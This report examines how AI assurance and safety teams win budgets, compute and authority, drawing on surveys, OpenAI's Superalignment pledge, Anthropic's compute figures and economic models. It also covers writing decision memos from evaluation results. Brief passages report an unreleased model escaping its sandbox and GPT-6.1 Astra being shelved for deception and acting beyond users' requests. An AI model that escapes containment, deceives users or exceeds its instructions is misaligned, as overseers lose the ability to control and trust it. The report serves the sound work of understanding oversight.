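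Reuel and colleagues found that about 9% of companies reached the top level for organisational measures such as governance and training, but only 0.8% did for operational measures, meaning safeguards in the AI systems themselves. The gap may partly reflect decoupling, where companies adopt policies without carrying them out, but some of it comes from the scoring. The organisational questions gave partial credit, so a company could reach the top level with slightly more than half its answers at the maximum and the rest one step below. On the operational questions, a safeguard earned 100 points if it was fully in place and nothing otherwise, so a company halfway through introducing every safeguard would score zero.

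Four of the seven authors work at Accenture, a consultancy that sells help closing this kind of gap. The average operational score, about 35, is more informative than the comparison. It means that companies had fully introduced roughly a third of the safeguards relevant to the risks they had identified.

None of these figures measures budgets, and a company can have the team, the ethics board and the executive and still give them nothing to spend beyond their salaries. The MIT Sloan Management Review survey, also written up with a consultancy, comes closer, but it recorded opinions about investment rather than actual spending. Independent figures on what companies spend on AI assurance would be much more useful than another survey of their intentions.

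### Where the team sits

None of these researchers compared similar companies that put their teams in different places, so their work doesn't show whether the retailer's testers would have done better in another part of the company. The table below therefore combines what practitioners reported with some inference from who manages whom.

| Placement | Budget | Information | Power to stop a release |
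|---|---|---|---|
| Central team | pays its own staff, but may need product teams to fund data and fixes | covers many products, often late | usually advice only |
| Inside a product team | competes with product features | earliest and most detailed | weak, because the product manager is the boss |
| Under legal or risk | can use the company's concern about compliance | depends on what product teams disclose | stronger where a rule requires approval |
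| Reporting to the board | directors can protect it | broad, but in summary form | strongest on paper, slow in practice |

The retailer has a central team, and so did some of the companies in Ali and colleagues' interviews, but product teams can avoid a central team. One director at a large technology company said that he had never needed to consult the fairness team, and that a small team could not keep auditing every product. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms, so he may have needed the team more than he thought. But he was right that a small team can't audit everything. Somebody has to decide which products three testers will examine, and without a rule the product managers will decide.

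If one of the retailer's testers had worked inside the product team, they might have spotted the missing applicants in the spring, before anyone had trained the model. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed had better experiences when they joined a project early, because their suggestions could still affect its direction. But the tester would have had to ask their own manager for the $200,000, and testers inside product teams are probably the easiest to overrule, even though they know the most about the product. People in this position told Rakova and colleagues that they often had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or customer losses, whether or not those measures suited it.

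A tester in the legal department could have warned that the tool might break age discrimination law. Deng and colleagues report that this kind of argument works particularly well in companies with established compliance departments, which already have attention and money. But a legal requirement to test doesn't guarantee competent testing. A few studies of finance, healthcare and human resources found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. Bank validators are better off, at least in principle, because the Federal Reserve expects them to have that expertise.

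Reporting to the board would have let the testers appeal to someone above the product manager. The best evidence for this arrangement comes from the older field of corporate privacy. Rakova and colleagues summarise research by Bamberger and Mulligan, who recommended putting privacy on the board's agenda to secure attention and resources. They also recommended a senior privacy specialist who worked across departments, and more expertise within the business units. Access to the board may not be enough on its own. If the retailer's directors next meet in November, they will hear about the October launch after it has happened.

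An internal AI review board could meet more often than a board of directors, but it has much less power. Deng and colleagues found that these review boards are still fairly rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process. Many of the ethics boards at the 45.5% of companies that have one may be of this kind.

At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran after their interviews, several groups proposed giving people at many levels, from ordinary employees to outside investors, the power to veto an AI system. Nobody would be able to overrule the veto for other reasons. The participants were a self-selected group with an interest in responsible AI, and they did not report that the idea had worked.

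If the testers could veto the tool's launch until they had better data, the product manager would have a good reason to find $200,000, and to invite the testers in before August next time. But testers who lose nothing from delays may block too much, and product managers may hide things from them in response. One of the Swiss interviewees, imagining being a business manager keen to see a project through, said, "I might consider ways to circumvent such checks". A veto is therefore useful only if the testers can find out what the company is about to launch.

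## Compute, staff and authority for safety teams at frontier developers

The retailer's testers needed $200,000, which a large company can usually find if it wants to. A safety team at a frontier developer needs time on specialised chips, which even a rich company can run out of. Anthropic can switch its chips between research and paying customers, and it has usually had fewer than it could use, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Any chip time its safety team gets therefore has to come from other teams or customers.

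Paying customers can be a safety team's toughest competitors for compute. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan so that it could keep serving existing ones (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). When a company is turning away paying customers, it gives up revenue with every chip it assigns to a safety team.

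Researchers need compute because they mostly test ideas by running experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress in AI software as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, a team that doubles its staff but gets no more compute speeds up by 46%. A team with all its planned staff but only a tenth of its planned compute works at about 35% of the planned speed. This suggests why a manager can't make up for refused compute just by approving more hires, although the formula describes AI research in general and some safety work needs far fewer chips.

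### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by the well-known researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but disbanded the team after ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) describes what happened in between, based on accounts from about six anonymous people who knew the team's work.

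OpenAI's pledge of 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" was vague about what that compute included and when the team would get its share. The phrase seems to mean the capacity OpenAI had in July 2023, perhaps including chips it had ordered but not yet received. That amount was fixed, while the company's total compute kept growing. One source said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% a year until a very large final allocation.

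Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of yearly capacity in July 2023 and its capacity then doubled every year. The doubling rate is invented to show how much the readings differ.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2.5% |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.6% |
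| Mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 2.1% |

OpenAI could have given the team 20 units or 1 in the first year and still claimed to be keeping its promise. Even on the most generous reading, the team would receive only about 5% of the 1,500 units the company would use over the four years.

All of Kahn's sources said the team never got close to 20% of the July 2023 compute. On the last reading in the table, OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise, because it still had three years left to provide the compute, although the team no longer existed. OpenAI's researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between the quarterly budget meetings, and according to the sources, executives routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. These refusals are better evidence of how the company treated the team than the shortfall is, because they don't depend on how anyone reads the pledge.

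Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered these refusals, and other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. McGrew presumably also oversaw capability research. If so, the team was asking for chips from the person responsible for the work it was competing with. The EU code tries to balance this arrangement with a separate risk executive.

The sources also thought the team had lost its sponsor. In November 2023 Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and nobody else on the team had enough influence to win compute. Five sources said the shortage got worse after this, but another said it had existed from the start. If so, losing Sutskever can't fully explain it.

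Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn, so their reasons are unknown. They may have thought the proposed experiments were a poor use of compute. The team still published one set of experiments, in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but a source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

### Safety teams at OpenAI since 2024

When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They described an approach with much more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on controlling future ones. This shift from safety research towards assurance could be sensible, but it didn't help a team that OpenAI had created to do the research.

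OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 people remaining on Superalignment to other parts of the company. At least six other safety researchers had left in the preceding months. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who led a team that advised OpenAI on its readiness for more powerful AI, announced that he was leaving and that the company was breaking up his team too.

Departures can give a safety team some bargaining power, because frontier developers compete fiercely for researchers. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes using this competition deliberately in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing their own strategy, so the account deserves some caution. At OpenAI, resignations from a safety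 team drew a public reply from Altman within days, but came too late to save the team. Former employees also had a strong reason to keep quiet, because their exit agreements let the company take back shares they had already earned if they criticised it. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was fixing it.

Resources moved towards safety again in August 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where researchers test it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's concern to an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and to early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety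 framework. OpenAI said it would secure its research environments, expand its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and advance alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead. The percentage matches the Superalignment pledge, but this compute is used to supervise models that are already running, not to research future ones. A company can greatly increase its spending on safety while its safety researchers still wait for chips.

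### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026 Anthropic published a figure for compute it had already used, which is easier to check than a promise. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Anthropic says it included the last measure because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

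Anthropic found that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety research. Within the part of research and development that AI carried out, the share was about 12%. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, notes that Anthropic didn't count work that improves both safety and capability, or the compute that runs its safety classifiers, the programs that screen models' inputs and outputs for misuse. Anthropic therefore considers 6% a conservative estimate. It also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a small share of the chips could support a larger share of the researchers.

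One week of data can show roughly how large safety's share of compute is, but not whether the safety team is gaining or losing compute. Suppose safety research uses 6 units every week and capability research uses 94. If a big training run finishes and capability research drops to 44 units, safety's share doubles to 12% even though the amount of safety work hasn't changed. An outsider would need the absolute amounts over many weeks to see the trend, and preferably the number of requests that managers refused.

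The 6% also leaves compute used to serve customers out of the denominator. If paying customers used a third of Anthropic's compute and research used the rest, safety research would get about 4% of the total. A company in that position could accurately report about 4%, 6% or 12%.

Anthropic calls these measurements a prototype and says that comparing companies would require a shared method and independent checks. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, and Amodei says the evaluators have begun work. For other developers, outsiders often have to rely on estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, but its two categories are research and development, which includes safety research, and inference (running finished models). OpenAI's 20% figure for monitoring is a partial disclosure,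 and it covers work much closer to the classifiers that Anthropic left out than to safety research.

The best-known target comes from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The target covers salaries as well as compute, and a wider range of work, so Anthropic could in principle be closer to it than its 6% compute figure suggests. But staff can close only part of the gap. If compute made up 80% of a developer's research budget and salaries the rest, with 6% of the compute going to safety, safety's share of the budget would reach only about 25% even if every researcher worked on it. At that ratio, Anthropic could meet the target only by counting much of the work it excluded from the 6% because it served two purposes.

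### Who should give up the chips

A developer can give safety research more compute only by taking it from customers or capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model to compare these two sources.

Gan starts with a company that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. These shares are assumptions, though the 5% is close to Anthropic's figure. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. The company's total compute doubles every six months.

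Capability research has diminishing returns in the model, so if the company halves that research's share of compute, progress slows to about 71% of its previous pace. Because compute is growing so fast, this delays the end of the period by only about four months.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S. At the starting allocation, half of this learning would happen without dedicated compute, for example from studying models already in use. The other half depends on compute, again with diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

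The danger is that humans permanently lose control of AI. It grows as models become more capable, and safety knowledge reduces it. In any month, the hazard is:

(risk of operating at the current capability + risk per capability gain × speed of gains) × e^(−S)

Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives H, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Suppose the company moves one percentage point of compute to safety research. If it takes the compute from serving customers, their service gets worse and more capable models arrive on the same dates as before. If it takes the compute from capability research, it reaches each dangerous level of capability later, when it knows more about safety. It also spends longer at each level, which adds some risk, but overall this still removes about 25% more hazard than taking the compute from customers.

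Taking compute from capability research has a hidden cost to customers, though. It delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days per percentage point. Once the period ends, capability research no longer needs its half of the chips, and customers might be able to use them. The delay is expensive if they can and cheap if they can't. Gan compares the two sources by how much hazard they remove for each unit of service that customers lose:

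| Chips freed at the end | Customers give up compute | Capability research gives up compute |
|---|---|---|
| All can serve customers | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| None can serve customers | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The answer changes when customers' share after the takeoff period is 63.5%, which would require customers to be able to use about 37% of the freed chips. Customers are the cheaper source above that level, but capability research should also contribute below it.

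The model's main answer also depends on its assumption that capability research starts with 50% of the compute. If the starting share is above about 64%, capability research becomes the cheaper source even when all freed chips are usable, which is the case least favourable to it. Gan notes that in one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If most of that was capability research, the model's main answer is wrong for that company, and capability research is the cheaper source even in the least favourable case.

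In Gan's main case, the company is allowed to cut customers' services by 11.5% over the takeoff period. If each use's share of compute stays constant over that period, the company can reduce the customer share from 45% to about 35% and roughly triple the safety share, to just under 15%. Using more of the safety compute early is better still, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later hazard. With that timing, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%.

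Gan doesn't offer either percentage as an estimate of the real risk. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The example also includes a judgement that a safer approach would cut the risk to 40%. Gan interprets that approach as a year-long pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on what someone already believes about safety research. If the starting risk is 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%. In both cases H falls by nearly half, so most of the difference between 51% and 14% comes from the starting assumption.

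If an executive says there are no spare chips, a safety team could use the model to compare what would be lost by taking chips from each current use. The model is less useful for getting the executive to agree, because it assumes that the company has no aims of its own and that a regulator can observe how the company uses its compute and enforce the chosen split. A developer worried that a rival will ship first has its own aims, and Superalignment had no regulator to appeal to.

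### Auditing a compute claim

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to make the division of compute visible. Their main purpose is to let outsiders verify that a company has slowed its capability research, but the same records could show whether it had kept a promise to its safety team. The proposal, from November 2026, has four steps:

1. The company logs every job it runs, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the user or owner, and other details such as the code and data.
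2. It converts the different chips into one unit, sorts the jobs into capability and non-capability work using both AI and human reviewers, and estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of a random sample of about 30 non-capability projects.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

In one example of a company that isn't slowing down, capability research takes 64% of compute and serving customers takes 19%. Another 2% serves customers but also produces training data. Safeguard classifiers and non-capability research take 4% each, and 7% is idle. If the company slowed down, capability research would fall to 20% and serving customers would rise to 51%.

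Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements carry penalties, first in the safety frameworks that California law requires and later in financial disclosures. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the numbers carefully themselves. Executives could still lie, and a company could honestly report its own chips while running experiments on someone else's.

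They also concede that the basic method isn't robust enough against a company trying to beat it. With additional measures, they think the error could be kept to about 6%, which is good enough to tell 66% from 20%. But if that means six percentage points of total compute, the error is larger than the 4% that goes to non-capability research in their example, and an auditor couldn't reliably tell whether a safety team's share had doubled or disappeared. To check a promise like OpenAI's, an auditor would need to examine the safety projects directly.

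The harder problem is distinguishing safety projects from capability projects. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also more useful and easier to sell. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err in this direction, because companies under a limit would be tempted to relabel capability work as safety work. They acknowledge that a company could avoid all disputes by counting all its work as capability work, but then it would have no protected compute left for safety.

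A strict definition of safety work, which excludes anything that also makes models more useful, makes sense for slowing AI down, but it could hurt some of the safety teams it is meant to help. If a law capped capability work at 20% of compute, a safety team whose methods also made models more useful would have to compete for chips under the cap with the researchers training the next model. Its manager might get more compute by proposing narrower experiments with no commercial value. A looser definition would avoid this problem, but it would also let a company meet a safety target by relabeling research it already planned to do.

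### The release OpenAI shelved

Safety teams need compute to run their tests, and someone must then act on the results. In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back.

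These results came from alignment tests, which examine how a model behaves rather than what it is able to do. A veto on those grounds is the kind of power that the ethics staff described in the previous section lacked. Jain's account doesn't make clear who made the decision, or whether the testers could have stopped the launch if Altman had wanted to go ahead.

Their influence may come partly from a standard that OpenAI set before the tests. Jain's talk of a "bar" suggests something like this, and a product manager finds it harder to argue with a failed standard than with a tester's opinion. But *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes a less clear-cut decision, in which OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence at completing tasks, which customers want, against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont also attributes the delay to concerns that the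 company's researchers raised, so people who were willing to object may have mattered as much as any written rule.

The events of the summer must have helped. OpenAI's executives had just dealt with a model that got out of its sandbox, so they could easily see why a model that exceeds its instructions could be a problem. A year earlier, the same test result might have looked like a curiosity. Releasing a model that had done badly in its own safety tests would also have been awkward that week. OpenAI announced its decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, a meeting that coincided with the signing of the White House Accord.

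Shelving the model probably also cost OpenAI less than it appears. The company was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which had so many users that capacity had run short. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, was ready in time for the UK institute to test it in the autumn. The testers and the sales staff may also have wanted the same thing, because a model that deceives its users is a worse product. Testers would find it harder to get a model shelved if it were honest and obedient with ordinary customers but dangerous in some rare situation, and no replacement were nearly ready.

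The decision didn't require OpenAI to give anyone more chips, which may be the biggest difference from Superalignment. That team wanted a large, continuing share of compute for research that might pay off years later. The Astra testers had a finding about one model, just before a launch, and executives could decide what to do about it in an afternoon. An earlier finding would have left more time for a fix, and OpenAI seems to be moving towards earlier testing. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, places alignment testing at internal deployment, when the company's own staff start using a model.

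The public knows about the shelved release partly because the Wall Street Journal reported it before OpenAI confirmed it. Journalists are less likely to hear of cases where executives discussed a worrying result and overruled the testers, so nobody outside the company can tell how often this happens.

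## Turning a test result into a decision and a budget request

The Astra testers had a finding relevant to an imminent release, but evaluators often report a score without giving executives a decision to make. The executives find the score interesting or alarming, then move on without deciding anything.

To turn a test score into a budget request, someone has to work out what the result implies about use outside the test, who could be harmed, how likely the harm is, how much it would cost, and whether the result crosses a threshold. They then set out the options and ask for one of them. At each step they add their own judgement and leave out some of the detail.

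### From a score to a range of losses

Suppose a British company plans to release an AI agent on 1 March 2027. Its assurance team gives the agent ten tasks that each involve breaking into a mock company network, and the agent completes six.

Ideally, the team chose those tasks with a decision in mind. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends identifying who will use an evaluation and which decisions depend on it before building it. Here the decision is whether to release on 1 March, so the team needs to know what criminals could do with the agent, and its rank on a leaderboard wouldn't help much.

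The score is only a rough estimate. If the ten tasks were a random sample of similar tasks, the agent's true success rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. Scores also depend on how testers set up the test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found three organisations reporting scores from 84.7% to 98.9% for the same model on the same maths test. Of the public results they collected, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.

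The team then has to judge what six mock break-ins imply about real ones, and specialists can disagree sharply about this. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a two-hour workshop with cybersecurity experts. The researchers described the hardest hacking puzzle that a hypothetical model could solve, then asked how likely a criminal group using that model would be to create working malware for an attack on a large company. The experts started from a 25% chance without AI. Their estimates rose to 30–35% with the models of the time, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole set of puzzles.

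The experts worked in two groups, whose views diverged even though they saw the same material. One group thought many criminals had limited skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other expected only a small effect, because it thought the puzzles were too tidy to represent real malware work, which involves many connected problems. Only seven people finished all the estimates, and the researchers discarded the answers of two people who had misread the question, so the percentages are weak evidence and the disagreement is more useful. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more puzzles wouldn't settle the disagreement, and recommended tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

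The invented team concludes that its agent could help criminals attack small organisations with weak security, such as clinics and local councils. Nobody was defending the mock networks in its test, so the team learned little about attacks on a bank. Its note therefore names small organisations as the victims and leaves out banks, even though banks might have caught the executive's attention better.

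To put a range on the harm, the team can borrow a method from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They split the yearly damage from a type of attack into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. The team's guesses look like this:

| | Low | Central | High |
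|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups that get past the safeguards | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Attempts per group each year | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Increase in the chance of success | 1.5 points | 3 points | 6 points |
| Damage per successful attack | £100,000 | £200,000 | £400,000 |
| Extra damage each year | £0.75 million | £6 million | £48 million |

The team is unlikely to underestimate every factor at once, or to overestimate every one, so the usual way to combine its ranges is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the errors are unrelated and the distributions are lognormal, then 90% of the simulated results fall between about £2 million and £20 million.

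That narrower range also depends on the judgement that errors in the different estimates are unrelated. They may well be related, because an expert who overrates the agent will probably overrate both its popularity with criminals and its success rate. Murray and colleagues partly deal with this by drawing all the values in each run from a single expert.

Their results also depended heavily on who made the estimates. For a ransomware attack on smaller businesses, they collected estimates from nine human experts and from language models simulating experts. The humans estimated a much larger increase in risk than the models did, in some cases more than ten times as large. One human put a factor at a third of its level without AI, apparently having ignored the starting figure. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers to help experts pinpoint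 their disagreements, and an assurance team could use its own table in the same way.

When the team converts harms to pounds, it leaves some out. A clinic that loses its records for a week may cancel appointments, and an estimate of repair bills won't include the effect on patients.

### Where a threshold helps

A threshold is a result, fixed in advance, that triggers a stated action. The invented company's published safety rules require extra safeguards for any agent that completes at least five of the ten tasks. The agent completed six, so the team doesn't have to persuade anyone that the result is bad enough to act on. The threshold that OpenAI seems to have set for Astra works the same way.

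With only ten tasks, though, chance matters. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time would still reach the threshold in about 37% of tests, while one that succeeds 60% of the time would fall short in about 17%. If the company used 40 tasks and a threshold of 20, those error rates would fall to about 13% and 7%. The team then has a decent argument for a larger test set, because the executive can see that the money would reduce both needless delays and mistaken releases.

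Murray and colleagues object to capability thresholds because they don't measure risk. A company that adds safeguards after crossing one can't tell how much risk it has removed, or whether it has done enough. They would like regulators to define thresholds in terms of expected harm. But a harm threshold would depend on estimates that vary enormously between experts, and a product manager could get back under it by choosing an expert with a lower estimate. The invented team therefore uses the score to trigger a decision and the damage estimate to help choose a response.

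Somebody still has to choose the threshold for an acceptable score. Reuel and colleagues built a public website that presents test results to officials and other readers, but they left out verdicts on whether a score is good enough because that depends on the country and the use.

### The same finding for an evaluator, an executive and a minister

The evaluator might write:

> The agent completed 6 of 10 intrusion tasks, compared with 2 of 10 for the previous model. It had one attempt per task and no human assistance, and its cyber safeguards were disabled. Two of the four failed runs were still making progress when they reached the compute limit. The simulated networks had no active defenders.

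This is a good summary for another evaluator. For the chief executive, the team turns it into half a page:

> We recommend moving the agent's release from 1 March to 12 April and spending £300,000 on longer tests and a filter that blocks misuse. We need a decision by 15 January. In our tests, the agent broke into 6 of 10 mock company networks with no human help, compared with 2 for the previous model. Under our published safety rules, any agent that breaks into 5 needs extra safeguards before release. Criminals could use this agent against small organisations with weak security, such as clinics. We estimate £2 million to £20 million of extra damage a year, mostly to the victims. Our experts disagree about how much it would help a real attacker, and our mock networks had nobody defending them. The delay would cost about £1.5 million in sales. We could keep the March date by removing the agent's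 ability to run commands on other machines, but that would cost about £2.5 million. Releasing it unchanged would break our safety rules, which are in our contracts with three customers worth £9 million a year. We will report on the filter by 5 April.

The team has moved the request to the top, with a date, so an executive who reads only one sentence still knows what to decide. It has replaced "intrusion tasks" with "mock company networks" because only evaluators know what an intrusion task involves. It has also cut the mention of the compute limit, but that limit is the reason for the longer tests, so the team should be ready to explain it. It has kept the caveat about the lack of defenders because the executive would probably overrate the danger without it.

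The contracts are new. Most of the damage would fall on outsiders, so the finance chief may need another reason to pay, and the £9 million provides one. The team has also included an option that keeps the March date, along with its cost, because an executive who wants that date will ask for one. The team admits that its experts disagree because the range would otherwise look like a measurement.

Now suppose a government testing body ran the same tasks and got the same score. Its director writes to the minister:

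> We ask you to approve, by 22 January, £2 million for 2027–28 so that we can test four major AI agents before their release. In our tests, a new agent broke into 6 of 10 mock networks. Criminals who got past its safeguards could use it against clinics and local councils. We estimate £2 million to £20 million of extra damage a year, and patients could lose appointments. Our experts disagree about how much the agent would help a real attacker. The developer intends to delay the release and add safeguards, but you have no power to require this. We expect four more agents next year and have the staff to test only one. The £2 million would pay for eight more staff and enough computing power to test all four. With £900,000, we could test two. Without new money, we could test one and would rely on the developers' own tests for the other three. The national cyber agency is already advising clinics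 and needs no decision from you.

The minister can't change the release date, so the director asks for something the minister can grant. The request mentions patients instead of sales and contracts because a minister answers to the public. It also covers next year's four agents instead of one, since a single worrying result doesn't explain why the body needs a larger budget. Officials often cut requests, and the director includes the £900,000 option to choose what would be lost. The last line stops the minister from spending the meeting on a problem that somebody else is handling.

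Corporate security chiefs describe doing something similar. *'Cyber security is a dark art'* (2022) reports interviews with 15 of them and six other senior people at publicly listed companies. One said that naming a type of ransomware "means nothing" to the board, so he explains how vulnerable the company is, what an attack might cost, what to do about it and how much that would cost. Another asks directors whether they want good practice or best practice, which gives them a choice of two budgets.

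### Advocates inside technology companies

Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025), in *RAI Advocacy*, looked at how people make such cases for responsible AI. They interviewed 22 people who considered themselves advocates for it, 16 of them at one large technology company that also employed two of the researchers. Eight had responsible AI in their job descriptions and six did formal work on it as volunteers. The other eight raised it when it came up. The researchers grouped what these people described into five challenges and 14 strategies:

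| Challenge | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Colleagues don't know about responsible AI | speak up at the right moment; use worrying examples; build an audience and adapt to it |
| They don't see why it matters for their product | show the business value; point to existing policies; build on values they already hold |
| They see advocates as opponents | sound like a partner; stress shared goals; avoid the label; talk through possible consequences |
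| Nobody is sure what the risks in a product are | ask people with different expertise; use short, concrete documents |
| Nobody is sure how to reduce the risks | accept small improvements; rely on a network of allies |

One advocate used a 50-row table to turn a gap into a staffing request. The table used "crawl, walk, run", a scale of progress that the company's executives already knew, and every row was red and marked "crawl". The executives asked how to get to "walk", and the advocate replied with a timeline and the number of people it would take. This was a clever approach because it led the executives to ask for the plan themselves. But marking every row red doesn't show which rows matter most, and the account doesn't include whether the advocate ever got the staff. Elsewhere in the interview, the same advocate said, "Making resource requests and getting shut down over and over again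 is taxing".

Another advocate stressed that allies need something to show their bosses, such as a single page, a few slides or a recording. An ally who only remembers a conversation can't repeat the argument accurately. In the invented company, the risk executive might take the decision note into a budget meeting that no tester attends, so the note has to make sense on its own. A general company guide isn't a substitute. One advocate found that sending a team to general resources produced more questions, and preferred to spend an afternoon writing a page for that team.

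Who delivers the message can also matter. One advocate suggested that if a leader cares about customer feedback, the person who normally brings it to them should present the responsible AI concerns.

Advocates also borrowed the language of security and privacy, which their companies took more seriously than responsible AI. One told a product team that its earlier decision not to run AI on confidential emails was a responsible AI safeguard. The team then had less reason to see responsible AI work as an extra burden. This approach works less well for harms with no obvious equivalent in security or privacy, such as when a tool serves one group of customers badly.

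Some dropped the "responsible AI" label. One talked to product teams about good design from the user's point of view. Another asked people to imagine three things going wrong in a year and how to prevent them, without calling the session a responsible AI workshop. This can avoid a pointless argument about terms. It could also hide the work at budget time, since a finance chief who hears only about "good design" won't know there is a responsible AI team to fund.

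Advocates backed by a formal policy had an easier time. One said a review committee could tell a team, "you've got to meet this minimum bar, or you cannot ship". Several still preferred to try other arguments first.

These are advocates' own accounts of what they do. Duran and colleagues didn't measure whether any strategy won money or changed a product, and they didn't interview the executives whom advocates were trying to persuade. At least one careful presentation failed, and a better one might not have helped. An advocate worked with their managers on the business case for a responsible AI goal and argued that customers cared about it, but the executive kept treating it as an accusation that the technology was racist.

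### How boards and officials use reports

Reuel and colleagues asked about a dozen people, including five with policy roles, what they need from AI test results. All five said that policy staff need clear takeaways because they have little time for technical detail. They also wanted to know who had reported a score. The researchers therefore gave their website a summary view, which states what a test measures, its main caveat and its intended use. It replaces a list of missing settings with a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

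One of the five interviewees thought the site would save a huge amount of time. But three of the five ran or led evaluations for government agencies, so they knew far more about testing than most ministers and legislators do. The researchers also asked people what they wanted to read, but didn't observe what they decided.

Direct evidence on how company boards use AI evaluations is hard to find, so this paragraph draws on cybersecurity research instead. Briefing the board regularly doesn't seem to be enough to influence spending. SecurityBrief's *CISOs brief boards often but lack strategic influence* (2026) reports that 95% of security chiefs regularly update their boards, but only 10% influence financial decisions. According to IANS's *Boards Give CISO Cybersecurity Reporting a Mixed Grade* (2026), which covers the same research, directors thought the updates were strong on current risks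 and weak on emerging threats and AI. The research included only 17 directors, so their ratings are a rough guide at best.

For *Where Are We On Cyber?* (2025), Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse interviewed 18 executives, directors, security chiefs and consultants from large UK organisations in 2021. Security chiefs tried to describe cyber risk like any other business risk but struggled to make the comparison. Some outside directors avoided technical questions for fear of looking ignorant. Boards mostly discussed budgets, and directors were satisfied if executives told them the company was investing enough.

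This is convenient for an assurance team in one way, because the board is more used to deciding on a request for £300,000 than on a request for a six-week delay. A board that equates safety with spending may approve the money and never ask whether the testers can stop a launch.

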